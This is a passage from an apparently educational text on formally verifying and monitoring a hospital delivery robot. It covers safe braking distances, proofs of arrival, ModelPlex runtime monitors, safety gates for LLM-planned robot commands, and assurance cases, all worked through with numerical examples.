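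gap > *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b*.

In other words, if the robot brakes now, it will stop before anyone can reach it. At 1 m/s, the hospital robot needs a gap of more than 1.50 m.

The invariant is true at the start because the robot is standing still, so the condition doesn't apply yet. The main work is to show that each of the robot's three options keeps it true:

- **Braking.** Suppose the robot is driving at 1 m/s with a gap of 1.60 m, which is 10 cm more than it needs. After 0.05 s of braking, its speed is 0.95 m/s, and it and the person have together closed the gap by 9.9 cm. But at the lower speed the robot needs 9.9 cm less, so it still has 10 cm to spare. This is why the model lets the robot brake without passing any test.
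- **Accelerating.** At 1 m/s, the robot may do this only if the gap is more than 1.70 m. After 0.05 s, its speed is 1.05 m/s and the gap is just over 1.60 m, which is exactly the limit at that speed. The distance test is therefore just strict enough.
- **Standing still.** The robot isn't moving, so there is nothing to check.

The same algebra works for all values of the symbols, so every iteration of the loop preserves the invariant. The invariant implies safety because its right-hand side is positive whenever the robot is moving, so the gap must be positive too.

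Robots also drive along curves. The exact solutions for curved motion involve sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide every arithmetic statement that contains them. Mitsch and colleagues instead proved simpler facts that hold throughout the movement, such as that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position. The square's sides grow with the distance driven. These squares make the arithmetic manageable but overestimate where the robot can go, so the robot may have to stay about 1.4 times as far as necessary from an obstacle that lies diagonally from it.

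Further proofs cover the complications of a real corridor. There may be any number of people, and they may change speed or direction at any moment between the robot's decisions. If the robot knows its own position only to within 10 cm, it must stay an extra 10 cm away. If its brakes may be weaker than commanded, the formula uses the weakest braking possible.

### How tight spaces slow the robot down

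An engineer can also use the formula in reverse, to find the highest speed at which the robot may still accelerate when the nearest obstacle is a given distance away. Mitsch and colleagues use 1.25 m for a corridor and 0.25 m for a doorway. With the hospital robot's brakes and reaction time, the limits, rounded down, are:

| Distance to nearest obstacle | If obstacles are fixed | If people may walk at 1 m/s |
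|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m (corridor) | 1.48 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.25 m (doorway) | 0.61 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

These figures come from the formula because the paper's table of distances for passive safety repeats the values for fixed obstacles and has a few speeds in the wrong place.

The doorway also exposes a problem in the hospital's specification. Clause 3 limits how long the robot may stand in a doorway to 5 s, which doesn't prevent it from creeping through. If the word "stand" were removed to prevent this, the robot would break the limit even with nobody in its way, because at 0.12 m/s it takes about 8 s to drive one metre.

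A more powerful robot in a faster crowd may not get through. Suppose that acceleration and braking are both 2 m/s², people move at up to 2 m/s, and the robot decides every 0.1 s. Setting off from rest and stopping again takes 0.2 s, in which a person covers 0.4 m and the robot 2 cm, so the robot needs 0.42 m of clearance before it may move. The doorway leaves only 0.25 m, so the robot's top speed there is zero and the safety clause rules out going through. An engineer running a test would see only that the robot was stuck at the door, whereas the formula also shows which figures would have to change.

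### Proofs of arrival

Mitsch and colleagues proved four results about reaching a goal. The results differ in what else is on the road and in whether the robot arrives in at least one run or in every run.

| Task | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point on a straight lane | No obstacles; engine and brakes work; the goal region is long enough to stop in | Some run reaches the region, and no run overshoots it |
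| Cross an intersection | The obstacle keeps moving forwards, at or above a minimum speed | Some run gets across |
| Reach the point by a deadline | As for the first task, plus a long enough deadline | All runs arrive in time |
| Cross the intersection by a deadline | As for the second task, plus a long enough deadline | All runs get across in time |

The proof for the straight lane measures progress by the number of decisions left before the robot reaches the goal. This measure is the counterpart of an invariant. At 0.77 m/s the hospital robot moves 3.85 cm per decision. It has 59.5 m to drive before it is within half a metre of the delivery point, so it can get there in 1,546 decisions. The proof shows that when the goal is *n* decisions away, the robot can always make a decision that brings it to *n* − 1 decisions away. The robot therefore reaches the goal on at least one run. On other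 runs it may never arrive, because the model still lets it brake at any time.

At an intersection, the robot drives on if it can pass in front of the obstacle even when the obstacle speeds up, or behind it even when the obstacle slows to its minimum speed. Otherwise, the robot follows the usual rules for avoiding collisions. Without a minimum speed, the obstacle could stop in the middle of the intersection, and no policy would get the robot across.

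To prove that *all* runs meet a deadline, Mitsch and colleagues had to take away some of the robot's freedom. On the straight lane, it may no longer brake or wait whenever it likes. It must accelerate fully as long as it can still slow down before the goal region. If it starts from rest and approaches the goal at speed *v*, the deadline must be longer than

*v*/*A* + distance/*v* + *v*/*b* + *ε*.

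The four terms allow time for speeding up, driving, stopping and noticing that the trip has begun. The sum slightly overestimates the time needed because it ignores the distance the robot covers while speeding up.

The deadline for an intersection depends heavily on the minimum speed assumed for crossing traffic. Suppose the hospital robot is waiting 3 m from where two corridors cross, and a porter is pushing a bed towards the crossing from 5 m away. If the bed moves at 0.5 m/s or faster, it reaches the crossing within 10 s. The robot then needs up to 2.5 s to notice that the bed has passed and drive the 3 m, for a total of 12.5 s. If the bed may slow to 0.1 m/s, the total is 52.5 s, which is longer than the trip allows. These figures treat the bed as a point, so a real calculation would have to add the time its full length takes to clear the crossing.

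None of the four results covers a robot that steers around people on its way to a goal. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) note that for obstacle avoidance, arrival is hard to state, let alone prove. They therefore left obstacle avoidance to the planner and proved that a robot following curved paths between waypoints stays within a set tolerance of the path and keeps to the speed limits. They also proved that it is possible to drive the rest of the path from every point along it. If the planner supplies waypoints and speed limits that avoid obstacles, the robot avoids them too, but the proof doesn't establish that the planner does so.

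### Ninety seconds and two doorways

The speed limits and the deadline condition together give an estimate for the hospital trip. Suppose the corridor is so busy that there is always somebody 1.25 m from the robot. Its limit is then 0.77 m/s, and the deadline condition gives

0.77 + 59.5/0.77 + 0.77 + 0.05 ≈ 79 s.

The robot takes about 8 s to cross a metre of narrow doorway at 0.12 m/s, instead of 1.3 s at 0.77 m/s, so the doorway adds about 7 s. The trip takes 86 s with one such doorway, but a second raises it to 93 s, over the 90 s limit.

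This estimate combines separate theorems, so it is an illustration and not a proved result. The deadline theorem applies to an empty lane and lets the robot go faster than 0.77 m/s in the middle of the trip, and the safety theorem has no deadline.

Even without doorways, the estimate conflicts with the specification, because a 79 s trip leaves 11 s to spare and assumption B allows people to delay the robot by up to 20 s. Assumption B looked sufficient because the original calculation used a constant speed of 1 m/s. In a corridor this crowded, the hospital would have to extend the deadline, promise it only for quieter hours or buy a robot with better brakes. By the same formulas, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² could drive at its full 1 m/s and complete a trip with two narrow doorways in less than 70 s.

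### Worst cases and what they cost

One objection is that the robot must keep its distance as if anybody might walk straight at it at top speed until they hit it, which hardly anyone does. The assumed 1 m/s limit on walking speed is also low for a public building. To cover a child running at 3 m/s, the robot would need 3.9 m of room at full speed. With 1.25 m of room, it could drive at only 0.29 m/s, and the trip would take more than three minutes.

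Mitsch and colleagues point out that engineers can set the limit from measurements, for example at two standard deviations above the average walking speed. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic. If speeds follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 walks faster than the limit, and the proof doesn't apply to an encounter with that person. A busy robot would meet such people every day, although most of them would not be walking towards it.

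The speeds above are low partly because the first model is so simple that a moving robot can only accelerate fully or brake fully. In a later, more detailed model, the robot can choose any acceleration in between and checks the distance for that choice. A robot holding a speed of 1 m/s then needs only 1.60 m between itself and a person. With 1.25 m of room, it can cruise at 0.82 m/s instead of 0.77, and in the narrow doorway at 0.17 instead of 0.12. Estimated the same way as before, the trip with two doorways takes less than 84 s, so the robot can now meet the deadline if nobody delays it.

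Another refinement measures the distance from the obstacle to the curve the robot will follow. A robot driving at 4 m/s around a circle of radius 0.32 m covers 4 m in a second, but never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started. The first model still requires it to stay clear of everything within 4 m.

The most useful refinement for a hospital gives each obstacle its own top speed. A door frame's is zero, so if there is no person near the doorway, the robot can go through at 0.61 m/s and lose less than half a second per metre. The proof assumes that the robot's sensors reliably distinguish people from door frames and detect anyone standing just behind the frame. This is a stronger assumption about the sensors than the proof needs without the refinement, and it requires its own evidence.

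### What the proof does not cover

The hospital robot's distances are based on braking at 1 m/s², but on a freshly mopped floor it may brake at only 0.7 m/s². Suppose it is driving at 1 m/s and starts to brake when a person is just over 1.50 m away, as the invariant permits. If the person keeps walking, they collide while the robot is still moving at nearly 0.4 m/s.

An engineer could use 0.7 m/s² in the formula from the start. The robot would then need 2.39 m of room at full speed, and with 1.25 m its limit would be 0.57 m/s. At that speed the trip takes well over 100 s, so a cautious assumption about the floor is alone enough to make the robot miss its deadline in a crowded corridor.

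Bohrer and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated their waypoint follower with several kinds of controller. More aggressive controllers performed better but broke the model's assumptions more often. A robot can check some of these assumptions as it drives, with monitors that engineers derive from the same proof.

The program on the robot may also differ from the rule in the model. Bohrer and colleagues closed much of this gap with tools that extend the proof to the machine code of the safety check, though their guarantee still assumes perfect sensing.

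### Who writes the proofs

These proofs took skilled work, even though KeYmaera, the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used, completed 85% of the steps automatically. The researchers did the rest by hand. Most of those steps were simple rearrangements of arithmetic, but the researchers also had to supply the invariants, the ideas on which the proofs depend. Because the proofs leave speeds, braking power and reaction times as symbols, a hospital that buys a robot with better brakes only has to put new numbers into the formula. But a robot that moves differently, such as sideways, needs a new proof.

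Language models have recently taken over much of this labour for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

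The proofs have a narrow scope. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points, inputs smaller than 64 MB, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. The proofs started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs and record any crash. Claude proved that no input within the size limit would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. In a robot's specification, this would be a safety clause. A library can satisfy it and still return wrong answers that the test's assertions don't catch.

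People don't have to read such proofs to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense along the way. But the checker can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes getting the specification, the model and the assumptions right.

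Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes turning results from a cryptography paper into a form that a computer can check. The hardest part for the staff was the definitions and theorem statements, rather than the proofs. People have to compare those definitions and statements with the original paper line by line. The staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until they were short and clear enough to read.

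The libraries in Anthropic's project don't involve physical motion, so its results don't show how well a language model would handle equations of motion. If a language model could find invariants for a moving robot, it would take over the step that Mitsch and colleagues had to do themselves. People would still have to read the theorem, because a proof checker would accept one that is vacuously true. For example, a typing error might make the starting condition require the robot's speed to be both zero and greater than zero. No robot can meet that condition, so the theorem would be true of every robot, including one that drives into people. Someone also has to measure how fast visitors walk in the corridor and how well the robot brakes after the floor has been mopped.

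## Checking decisions while the robot is working

The proof that the hospital robot can brake in time relies on a figure for its brakes, which can be wrong when the floor has just been mopped. A monitor checks only the trip in progress, but it does so under the actual conditions, including the state of the floor and the people nearby. Some monitors report a bad result after it occurs, while others reject a bad decision before the motors carry it out.

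### From a formula to a monitor

Engineers usually generate a monitor automatically from the formula, according to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues. People have to be able to trust the monitor, even though the robot's other software may contain mistakes.

The monitor for clause 5, which forbids idling for more than 2 s, needs little more than a counter. Every 0.05 s, the counter goes up by one if the robot is standing still with nothing in its way, and otherwise resets to zero. Forty-one idle readings in a row span 2 s, so the monitor reports a violation at the 41st. If the robot arrives before then, the monitor reports that the trip satisfies the clause.

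Until one of those events happens, the monitor has to give a third verdict, "undecided". Under the rule Bartocci and colleagues describe, a formula is satisfied if every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, violated if every continuation violates it, and undecided if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

| Requirement | Earliest "satisfied" | Earliest "violated" |
|---|---|---|
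| Never touch anyone while moving (clause 1) | Never during the trip | At the moment of contact |
| Arrive within 90 s (clause 4) | On arrival | At 90 s |
| Don't idle before arriving (clause 5) | On arrival | After 2 s of idling |
| Respond to a 20 s obstruction (clause 6) | Never during the trip | 25 s after the obstruction began |
| Arrive eventually, with no deadline | On arrival | Never |

The last row shows why a task clause needs a deadline. Without one, the verdict on a stuck robot remains "undecided" however long the robot stays stuck. A standing order such as "whenever the pharmacy calls, the robot eventually comes" is worse, because no finite recording can show that it was satisfied or violated. Bartocci and colleagues conclude that such a property is not worth monitoring. With a limit of ten minutes per call, a monitor can at least report a late response.

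Even with a deadline, a monitor can report a violation later than necessary. Suppose the robot has a top speed of 1 m/s and is still 40 m from the delivery point after 60 s. It can't arrive by the 90 s deadline, but the formula doesn't include the top speed, so a monitor built from it alone reports the violation only at 90 s. If the engineer adds the top speed, the monitor can report the violation 30 s sooner, and the robot can call a porter while there is still time to help.

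Engineers also choose how closely to tie the monitor to the robot's software. In lock-step, the software waits for the monitor's verdict before it continues, so the monitor can block an action. The wait adds to the robot's reaction time. If a check takes 0.01 s, a robot at full speed and a person walking towards it get 2 cm closer during the check. A monitor that runs separately causes no such delay but may report a violation late, which is acceptable when the violation is idling but not when it is a collision.

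### Rejecting a decision in time

A monitor generated directly from clause 1 would report a collision only once it had happened. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates this problem with a water tank. By the time a monitor detects that the tank has overflowed, it is too late to close the valve. To prevent a violation, the monitor has to check the robot's proposed action before the robot takes it.

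In the usual arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, a complex policy, perhaps a neural network, proposes an action and a monitor tests it. If the proposal fails, a simple fallback action replaces it. Only the monitor and the fallback need a proof, so programmers can change the policy without redoing one. Because the fallback needs a proof, Bohrer and colleagues kept theirs as simple as possible. It brakes their simulated car at the maximum rate without steering, although steering might reduce the braking needed.

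The fallback must still be safe when the monitor switches to it. According to the safe-distance formula, the hospital robot moving at 1 m/s can still brake in time when an approaching person is just over 1.50 m away. The monitor must add 10 cm to allow for the time until the next decision, so it has to reject "hold speed" at any distance of 1.60 m or less.

Suppose the monitor checks only whether the robot could stop in time if it braked now. At a gap of 1.52 m the check passes, so the monitor lets the robot drive on as the policy proposed, even though this is the last decision at which braking would prevent contact. At the next decision the gap is 1.42 m and the monitor triggers full braking, but the robot is still moving at about 0.08 m/s when it touches the person.

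Braking is also not always a safe fallback. A robot that brakes in the doorway of an operating theatre satisfies clause 1 but may break clause 3, and one that stops in front of a heavy bed leaves the porter to avoid a collision. A drone can't cut its motors in mid-air because it would fall. In a hospital, a better rule is for the robot to brake in open corridors but enter a doorway only if there is room to stop on the far side.

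### ModelPlex: was that move possible in the model?

The distances in the monitor are safe only if the model's figures for walking speed and braking are right. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, therefore also checks whether the behaviour of the robot and its surroundings fits the model.

The check takes two successive states, such as the positions and speeds before and after a decision, and tests whether at least one run of the proved model leads from the first to the second. If one does, the proof covers the second state, which *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes as inheriting the safety proof. If none does, the proof no longer applies and the fallback takes over.

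Searching for such a run during operation would be slow, because the model contains loops, free choices and equations of motion. ModelPlex does the work beforehand, using a theorem prover to reduce the question to an arithmetic test and to prove that passing the test implies that a run exists. The robot then only has to insert its measurements into the test.

The result for Mitsch and Platzer's water tank is a short list of comparisons. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.5, the controller adjusts the valves at least once a second, and the pipes carry at most 1 litre a second in either direction.

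- **The chosen flow** must lie between −1 and (10 − 9.5)/1 = 0.5 litres a second.
- **The new level** must equal the old level plus flow times elapsed time. After one second at 0.4 litres a second, that is 9.9 litres.
- **The elapsed time** must be no more than one second, and the level can't be negative.

If the sensor shows 9.95 litres instead of 9.9, the tank hasn't overflowed, but something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the model. A practical monitor tolerates small deviations caused by effects that the model leaves out.

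ModelPlex uses three monitors. The controller monitor tests the chosen action before the robot carries it out. The model monitor tests the observed result afterwards. The prediction monitor looks one decision ahead and tests whether the action would still be safe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that ModelPlex's conditions, unlike those of an ordinary Simplex monitor, come with a proof and cover the physics as well as the control software.

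The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor may react too late. Suppose the hospital robot is driving at 1 m/s and a child 2 m away runs towards it at 3 m/s. In 0.05 s the child covers 15 cm, three times the distance the model allows, and the model monitor triggers the brakes. But the robot is still moving at about half a metre per second when they collide. To prevent this, the engineer would have to allow for running children in advance and accept that the robot will drive more slowly. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no monitor can guarantee safety if reality can differ arbitrarily from the model.

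Measurement errors need similar treatment, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give only partial information about their state.

An engineer can also monitor the assumptions behind a model check. In *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017) checked a patrol drone's high-level software on the assumption that the command "go to this point" works. They wrote the assumption in signal temporal logic as a requirement that the drone stay inside a tube around the straight line to the point until it is close, and that it get there within a set time. They estimated the necessary width of the tube from recorded flights. During simulated patrols, the monitor detected the drone breaking the assumption. Because the formula includes a deadline, the monitor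 can report a drone that hovers in the tube without reaching the point, as well as one that drifts out.

### What false alarms do to a delivery

Each unnecessary rejection delays the robot. Suppose a reflection in the polished floor looks like a person, and the robot brakes to a standstill and waits 1.5 s before restarting. Stopping and restarting adds another second, so each false alarm delays the robot by 2.5 s. In an empty corridor, where the robot has 29 s to spare, it can have eleven false alarms and still deliver the medicine on time. On the most difficult trip that assumption B allows, it has only 4 s to spare, so a second false alarm makes the medicine late.

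The robot makes 1,220 checks in 61 s of driving, so a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 checks would cause an average of 1.2 false stops a trip. If the errors are independent, about a third of the most difficult trips would have at least two false stops and miss the deadline. At one false alarm per 10,000 checks, fewer than 1% of those trips would miss it.

The engineer could require two alarming readings in a row before the robot brakes. That would almost eliminate unnecessary braking caused by independent errors, but the robot would react 0.05 s later to real people and need another 10 cm of room at full speed. It would also do little about a reflection that lasts half a second. The engineer could instead let the robot accelerate again as soon as the alarm clears. A single false reading would then delay the robot by only a few thousandths of a second, but if the sensors missed a real person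 for one reading, the robot would speed up towards them.

Bohrer and colleagues measured how often a monitor steps in. They drove a simulated car around three courses with several controllers and counted how often each check failed. The figures here are for the slowest and fastest settings of their smoother type of controller.

| Course | Average speed | Controller check failed | Physics check failed |
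|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turns, slow setting | 3.95 m/s | 1.0% | 3.95% |
| Tight turns, fast setting | 4.69 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
| Medium turns, slow setting | 6.32 m/s | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Medium turns, fast setting | 12.6 m/s | 0.19% | 14% |
| Wide curves, slow setting | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |

On the tight turns, driving 19% faster nearly tripled the failures of the physics check. The car completed all these drives without a safety violation. But on the fast course, its motion differed from the model's two thirds of the time, so the proof does little to explain the lack of violations there. These figures are also optimistic because the simulator added no measurement errors.

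### Monitors that work from camera images

All these monitors need measurements such as "gap = 1.60 m". A robot that relies on cameras may not have these measurements, so an engineer would have to add a detector for each concept in the specification. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoid these detectors in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* by writing formulas about the images themselves.

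The method uses an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images of similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. The engineer supplies reference images of a concept, such as an empty gripper, and the monitor measures how far the current image's embedding is from the nearest reference. If the distance is below a threshold, the monitor treats the concept as present. The resulting true-or-false statements replace statements like "the robot is in the ward" in ordinary temporal formulas.

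In one example, the gripper must stay empty. The threshold is 0.409, and four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth exceeds the threshold, so the monitor reports a violation, and the gripper has grasped an object in that image.

Detection accuracy depends on the distance threshold used to decide whether a concept is present. Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set it from labelled recordings. The first finds the best balance between missed events and false detections. The second uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to limit missed events. For each recording, the engineer notes the largest distance at which the concept was actually present, then sorts these values. With 19 recordings and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest value. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, which might not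 be true after a hospital changes its lighting or uniforms.

In a simple simulated navigation task, the second method raised the share of real events detected from 83% to 93%. The share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%, so roughly one in five was false. If a hospital robot braked on such detections, it would be safer but would also make more unnecessary stops.

The researchers compared their monitor with other methods by F1 score, which combines those two shares into one number with a maximum of 1.

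| Test | Embedding monitor | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| Simulated arm, stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Simulated arm, picking and placing | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Recordings of real robot arms | 0.813 | 0.390 |

The large gap in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor was compared with a small vision-language model from 2024 on only five tasks. The monitor identified the order of the steps correctly in four of the five recordings. It failed on the fifth, where the encoder produced similar representations for different steps. Scores around 0.8 are useful for tracking a robot's progress but too low for a monitor that is the only protection against the robot hitting a patient.

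This monitor gives two verdicts instead of three, so for "eventually reach the goal" it reports a violation from the first image until the robot reaches it. An operator has to know that this violation means "not yet".

### Commands and plans that pass through a language model

Some robots take instructions in ordinary English, and a language model turns them into a plan. A dangerous instruction may lead to a dangerous plan. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks the instruction before planning begins.

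A language model first lists possible hazards in the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, along with any missing information. A second step matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that gives conditions that would prevent the harm. The system then applies fixed rules. It rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, asks a person if important information is missing or a hazard has no template, and otherwise authorises the command.

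The researchers tested SafeGate, with GPT-4o as its language model, on a benchmark of 230 commands. 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe, and the other 47 were ambiguous, which meant the robot should ask for clarification.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% | 91.3% |
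| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 12.0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate stopped all 100 unsafe commands and held up six of the 83 safe ones, four of them by asking a question. Both language models on their own were just as safe but far less useful, because they held up many more safe commands. SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands or plans against constraints, let many unsafe commands through.

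SafeGate was weak on ambiguous commands (the last column), querying only about a quarter of them. One of the paper's examples is a command to take a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, which doesn't specify what is in the bottle. For a robot that delivers medicine, questions like what the bottle contains are the most important to ask. The perfect score on unsafe commands is also limited evidence. By the zero-failure bound, 100 successes are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and the researchers wrote the benchmark for this study.

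Each authorised command comes with a "contract", which a monitor enforces during the task. The monitor checks some conditions before each action and others afterwards, and any violation halts the robot permanently. Obi and colleagues tried this on a real robot but published no rates for it. A permanent halt keeps a faulty planner from overriding the monitor, but in the hospital it would leave the robot wherever it was, still carrying the medicine.

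EvoPlan, from Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), replans instead of halting. A language model proposes a list of actions, and a program checks that each action is possible after the ones before it. Nav2 then turns each movement into points on the map, and the system checks them against a formula that limits speed and distance from people. If a movement fails, the robot keeps the part of the plan that passed and asks for a new plan for the rest.

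The researchers derived that formula from recordings of people steering robots along pavements by remote control. The recordings contained only acceptable driving, so the researchers made bad examples by altering them, for instance to make the robot speed or crowd someone. A search program then looked for a formula that accepted the originals and rejected the altered versions. It produced 17 "always" conditions. One keeps the robot at least 0.48 m from everything, and another raises that to 0.6 m when fewer than three people are around.

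This formula is a mediocre detector of contact with people. In a navigation simulator, it flagged 52% of the 1,696 contacts and falsely flagged 22% of the stretches without contact. It worked better as a shield for existing navigation policies. When a person is close, the shield predicts five steps ahead, and if the policy's action would violate the formula, the shield replaces it with the action that has the highest robustness. Each policy made 1,839 runs with the shield and 1,839 without it.

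| Policy | Success, without → with shield | Ended in collision, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| PointNav | 58.7% → 57.6% | 38.1% → 18.5% |
| MLP | 32.1% → 32.7% | 30.1% → 5.2% |

The shield prevented many collisions and barely reduced the number of successful runs, but it didn't turn the prevented collisions into successes. Assuming a run that ends in a collision can't also count as a success, the share of runs that failed without a collision rose from about 3% to 24% for PointNav and from 38% to 62% for MLP. The results were better on a driving benchmark with rules derived from driving logs, where collisions fell from 14 to 4 and the overall driving score rose slightly.

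Nukapotula and colleagues also ran the whole system on a real robot in an office, using a 1 m distance limit instead of the derived formula to trigger replanning. The robot redirected itself in a median of 0.22 s when someone came too close, and it never touched anyone. A completely new plan took a median of 18 s. The hospital robot had time for one such delay in an empty corridor but none on its most difficult trips.

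### A model checker on board

A robot needs a faster way to find an alternative when its path is blocked. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) put a small model checker on a wheeled robot that had a laser scanner and a Raspberry Pi 3 with one gigabyte of memory.

When the robot detects an obstacle, it builds a small model of its possible next moves, which are turning left, turning right and driving straight. It uses the laser scan to mark which of the resulting positions are safe. The checker then looks for a sequence of moves that satisfies `safe U (safe ∧ horizon)`, which means that the robot stays safe until it has open space ahead. To find one, the checker tries to refute the claim that no such sequence exists. Any counterexample it finds is a safe way out, and the robot uses it as a plan, whereas engineers normally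 treat a counterexample as a sign of a fault.

Planning took about 10 ms on average and never more than 22 ms, within the researchers' limit of 100 ms. An earlier system that connected the model checker SPIN to a simulated car took about three seconds, mostly to compile the model and pass messages. The check itself took 20 ms.

The robot made 90 runs out of a dead end, half with the model checker and half with a simple controller that reacted to one obstacle at a time. It had no collisions with the model checker and three with the simple controller, a difference that could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the robot took a shorter path out with the model checker. When the robot roamed freely for five minutes with the simple controller, it was trapped in a dead end for 89 s in one trial and spent 79 s there in another. With the model checker, it spent no time there in the first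 trial and 12 s avoiding it in the second.

Chandler and colleagues also give an informal proof that the robot can't get stuck in a corner by alternating left and right turns, although it could still loop in other ways, such as by always turning left. The proof and the experiments assume that nothing else moves, so the planner would need a model of walking people before it could work in a hospital corridor.

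### Hazards the monitor can't see and choices it can't undo

A monitor compares measurements with a formula, so it can't react to anything the sensors miss. If the laser passes through a glass door, the measured gap is 8 m and every check passes until the robot hits the glass. The checks on the overtaking video passed in the same way until the oncoming vehicle came into view. The remedy there was to count only the visible stretch as clear, but that doesn't help with glass, because the laser registers it as clear corridor. The robot needs a second kind of sensor, such as ultrasound or a bumper. A monitor also can't catch hazards that the specification leaves out. None of the hospital's six clauses mentions a trailing drip line, so a monitor would let the robot drive over one.

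A monitor also can't restore an option that an earlier decision removed. Suppose the robot follows a bed through the doorway of an operating theatre. The bed stops just beyond the door, and a nurse with a trolley comes up behind the robot. If the robot stays still, it breaks clause 3 after 5 s, and if it moves, it hits something. The monitor can only report the violation. EvoPlan's robot had a similar problem in one of five simulated missions through a crowded factory. It collided with a pedestrian after the densest group of people left it no acceptable new plan.

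The decision to enter the doorway was the last point at which a different choice could have helped the hospital robot. A monitor that checks 0.05 s ahead would have approved that decision because the doorway was clear and the robot could still brake. To reject it, the monitor needs a condition about the space beyond the door, which an engineer has to work out in advance by searching a model or proving a rule.

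## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The manager who decides whether the hospital robot may start work has a proof about braking, the results of a model search, a few hundred recorded trips and a monitor. None of these covers the whole specification, and each depends on conditions that the others don't test. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable. It starts from the claim that the robot is fit for a particular job in a particular place, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches the available evidence to each, which makes it easy to see which claims have none.

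### Dividing the claim

Leahy and colleagues describe how engineers decide whether the evidence for a conventional system is enough. Engineers can't confirm a target such as one accident per million hours before release, because collecting the data would mean putting unverified vehicles into service. Instead, they work out how reliable the sensors, control system and brakes must each be for the vehicle to meet the target.

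Suppose the hospital accepts one violation of clause 1 in 10,000 trips. It could allow sensor faults to cause one violation in 20,000 trips, and software and brake faults to cause one in 40,000 each. These limits add up to one in 10,000, and the total can't be higher even if the faults tend to occur together. By the 3/*n* bound, confirming the brakes' limit with whole trips would take 120,000 trips without a brake failure, or 125 days of continuous driving. If each trip involves one hard stop, an engineer can instead test the brakes alone. At five seconds a stop, that takes a week.

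The calculation works only if the list of causes is complete, and this list does not include a wrong map. Leahy and colleagues also expect the method to need changes for robots that interpret their surroundings and plan as they go.

### The hospital robot's assurance case

The results for clauses 2, 5 and 6 in this table are imaginary, while the others follow from the robot's figures.

| Clause | Method | Result | Assumption | What would overturn it |
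|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never moving at contact | Proof of the braking rule, enforced by a monitor | Holds in the model at every speed | People walk at 1 m/s or less, the robot brakes at 1 m/s², and its sensors detect everyone | A wet floor, a running child or a glass door |
| 2. Never enters a closed ward | Model search | No violation | The map is right and news of a closure arrives in time | A map error or a lost network connection |
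| 3. At most 5 s standing in a doorway | Model search | Holds only if the far side stays clear | Nobody boxes the robot in | A bed that stops just beyond the door |
| 4. Arrives within 90 s | Calculation, then timed trips | 86 s on the hardest permitted trip, but 93 s in a crowd with two narrow doorways | Assumptions A and B | Busy hours or weaker brakes |
| 5. No idling for more than 2 s | 200 trips, scored from a ceiling camera | No violation, so a rate below 1.5% | The test trips resemble ordinary ones | A newly polished floor that produces reflections |
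| 6. Responds to a 20 s blockage | 59 staged blockages | A response every time, so a failure rate below 5% | Calls reach a porter | A gap in the wireless network |

The evaluator scores clause 5 from a ceiling camera because the robot's own sensors might register a reflection as a person, which would make its idling look justified. The evaluator must stage blockages to test clause 6 because ordinary trips rarely trigger it.

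Each assumption needs a measurement before the robot starts work, a monitor afterwards, or both. Staff can measure walking speeds in the corridor for two weeks, and the robot can then log everyone who exceeds 1 m/s. The counter and stopwatch for assumption B run on every trip. Someone can test the brakes each week by timing a stop on a freshly mopped floor, and a monitor can compare commanded with actual braking.

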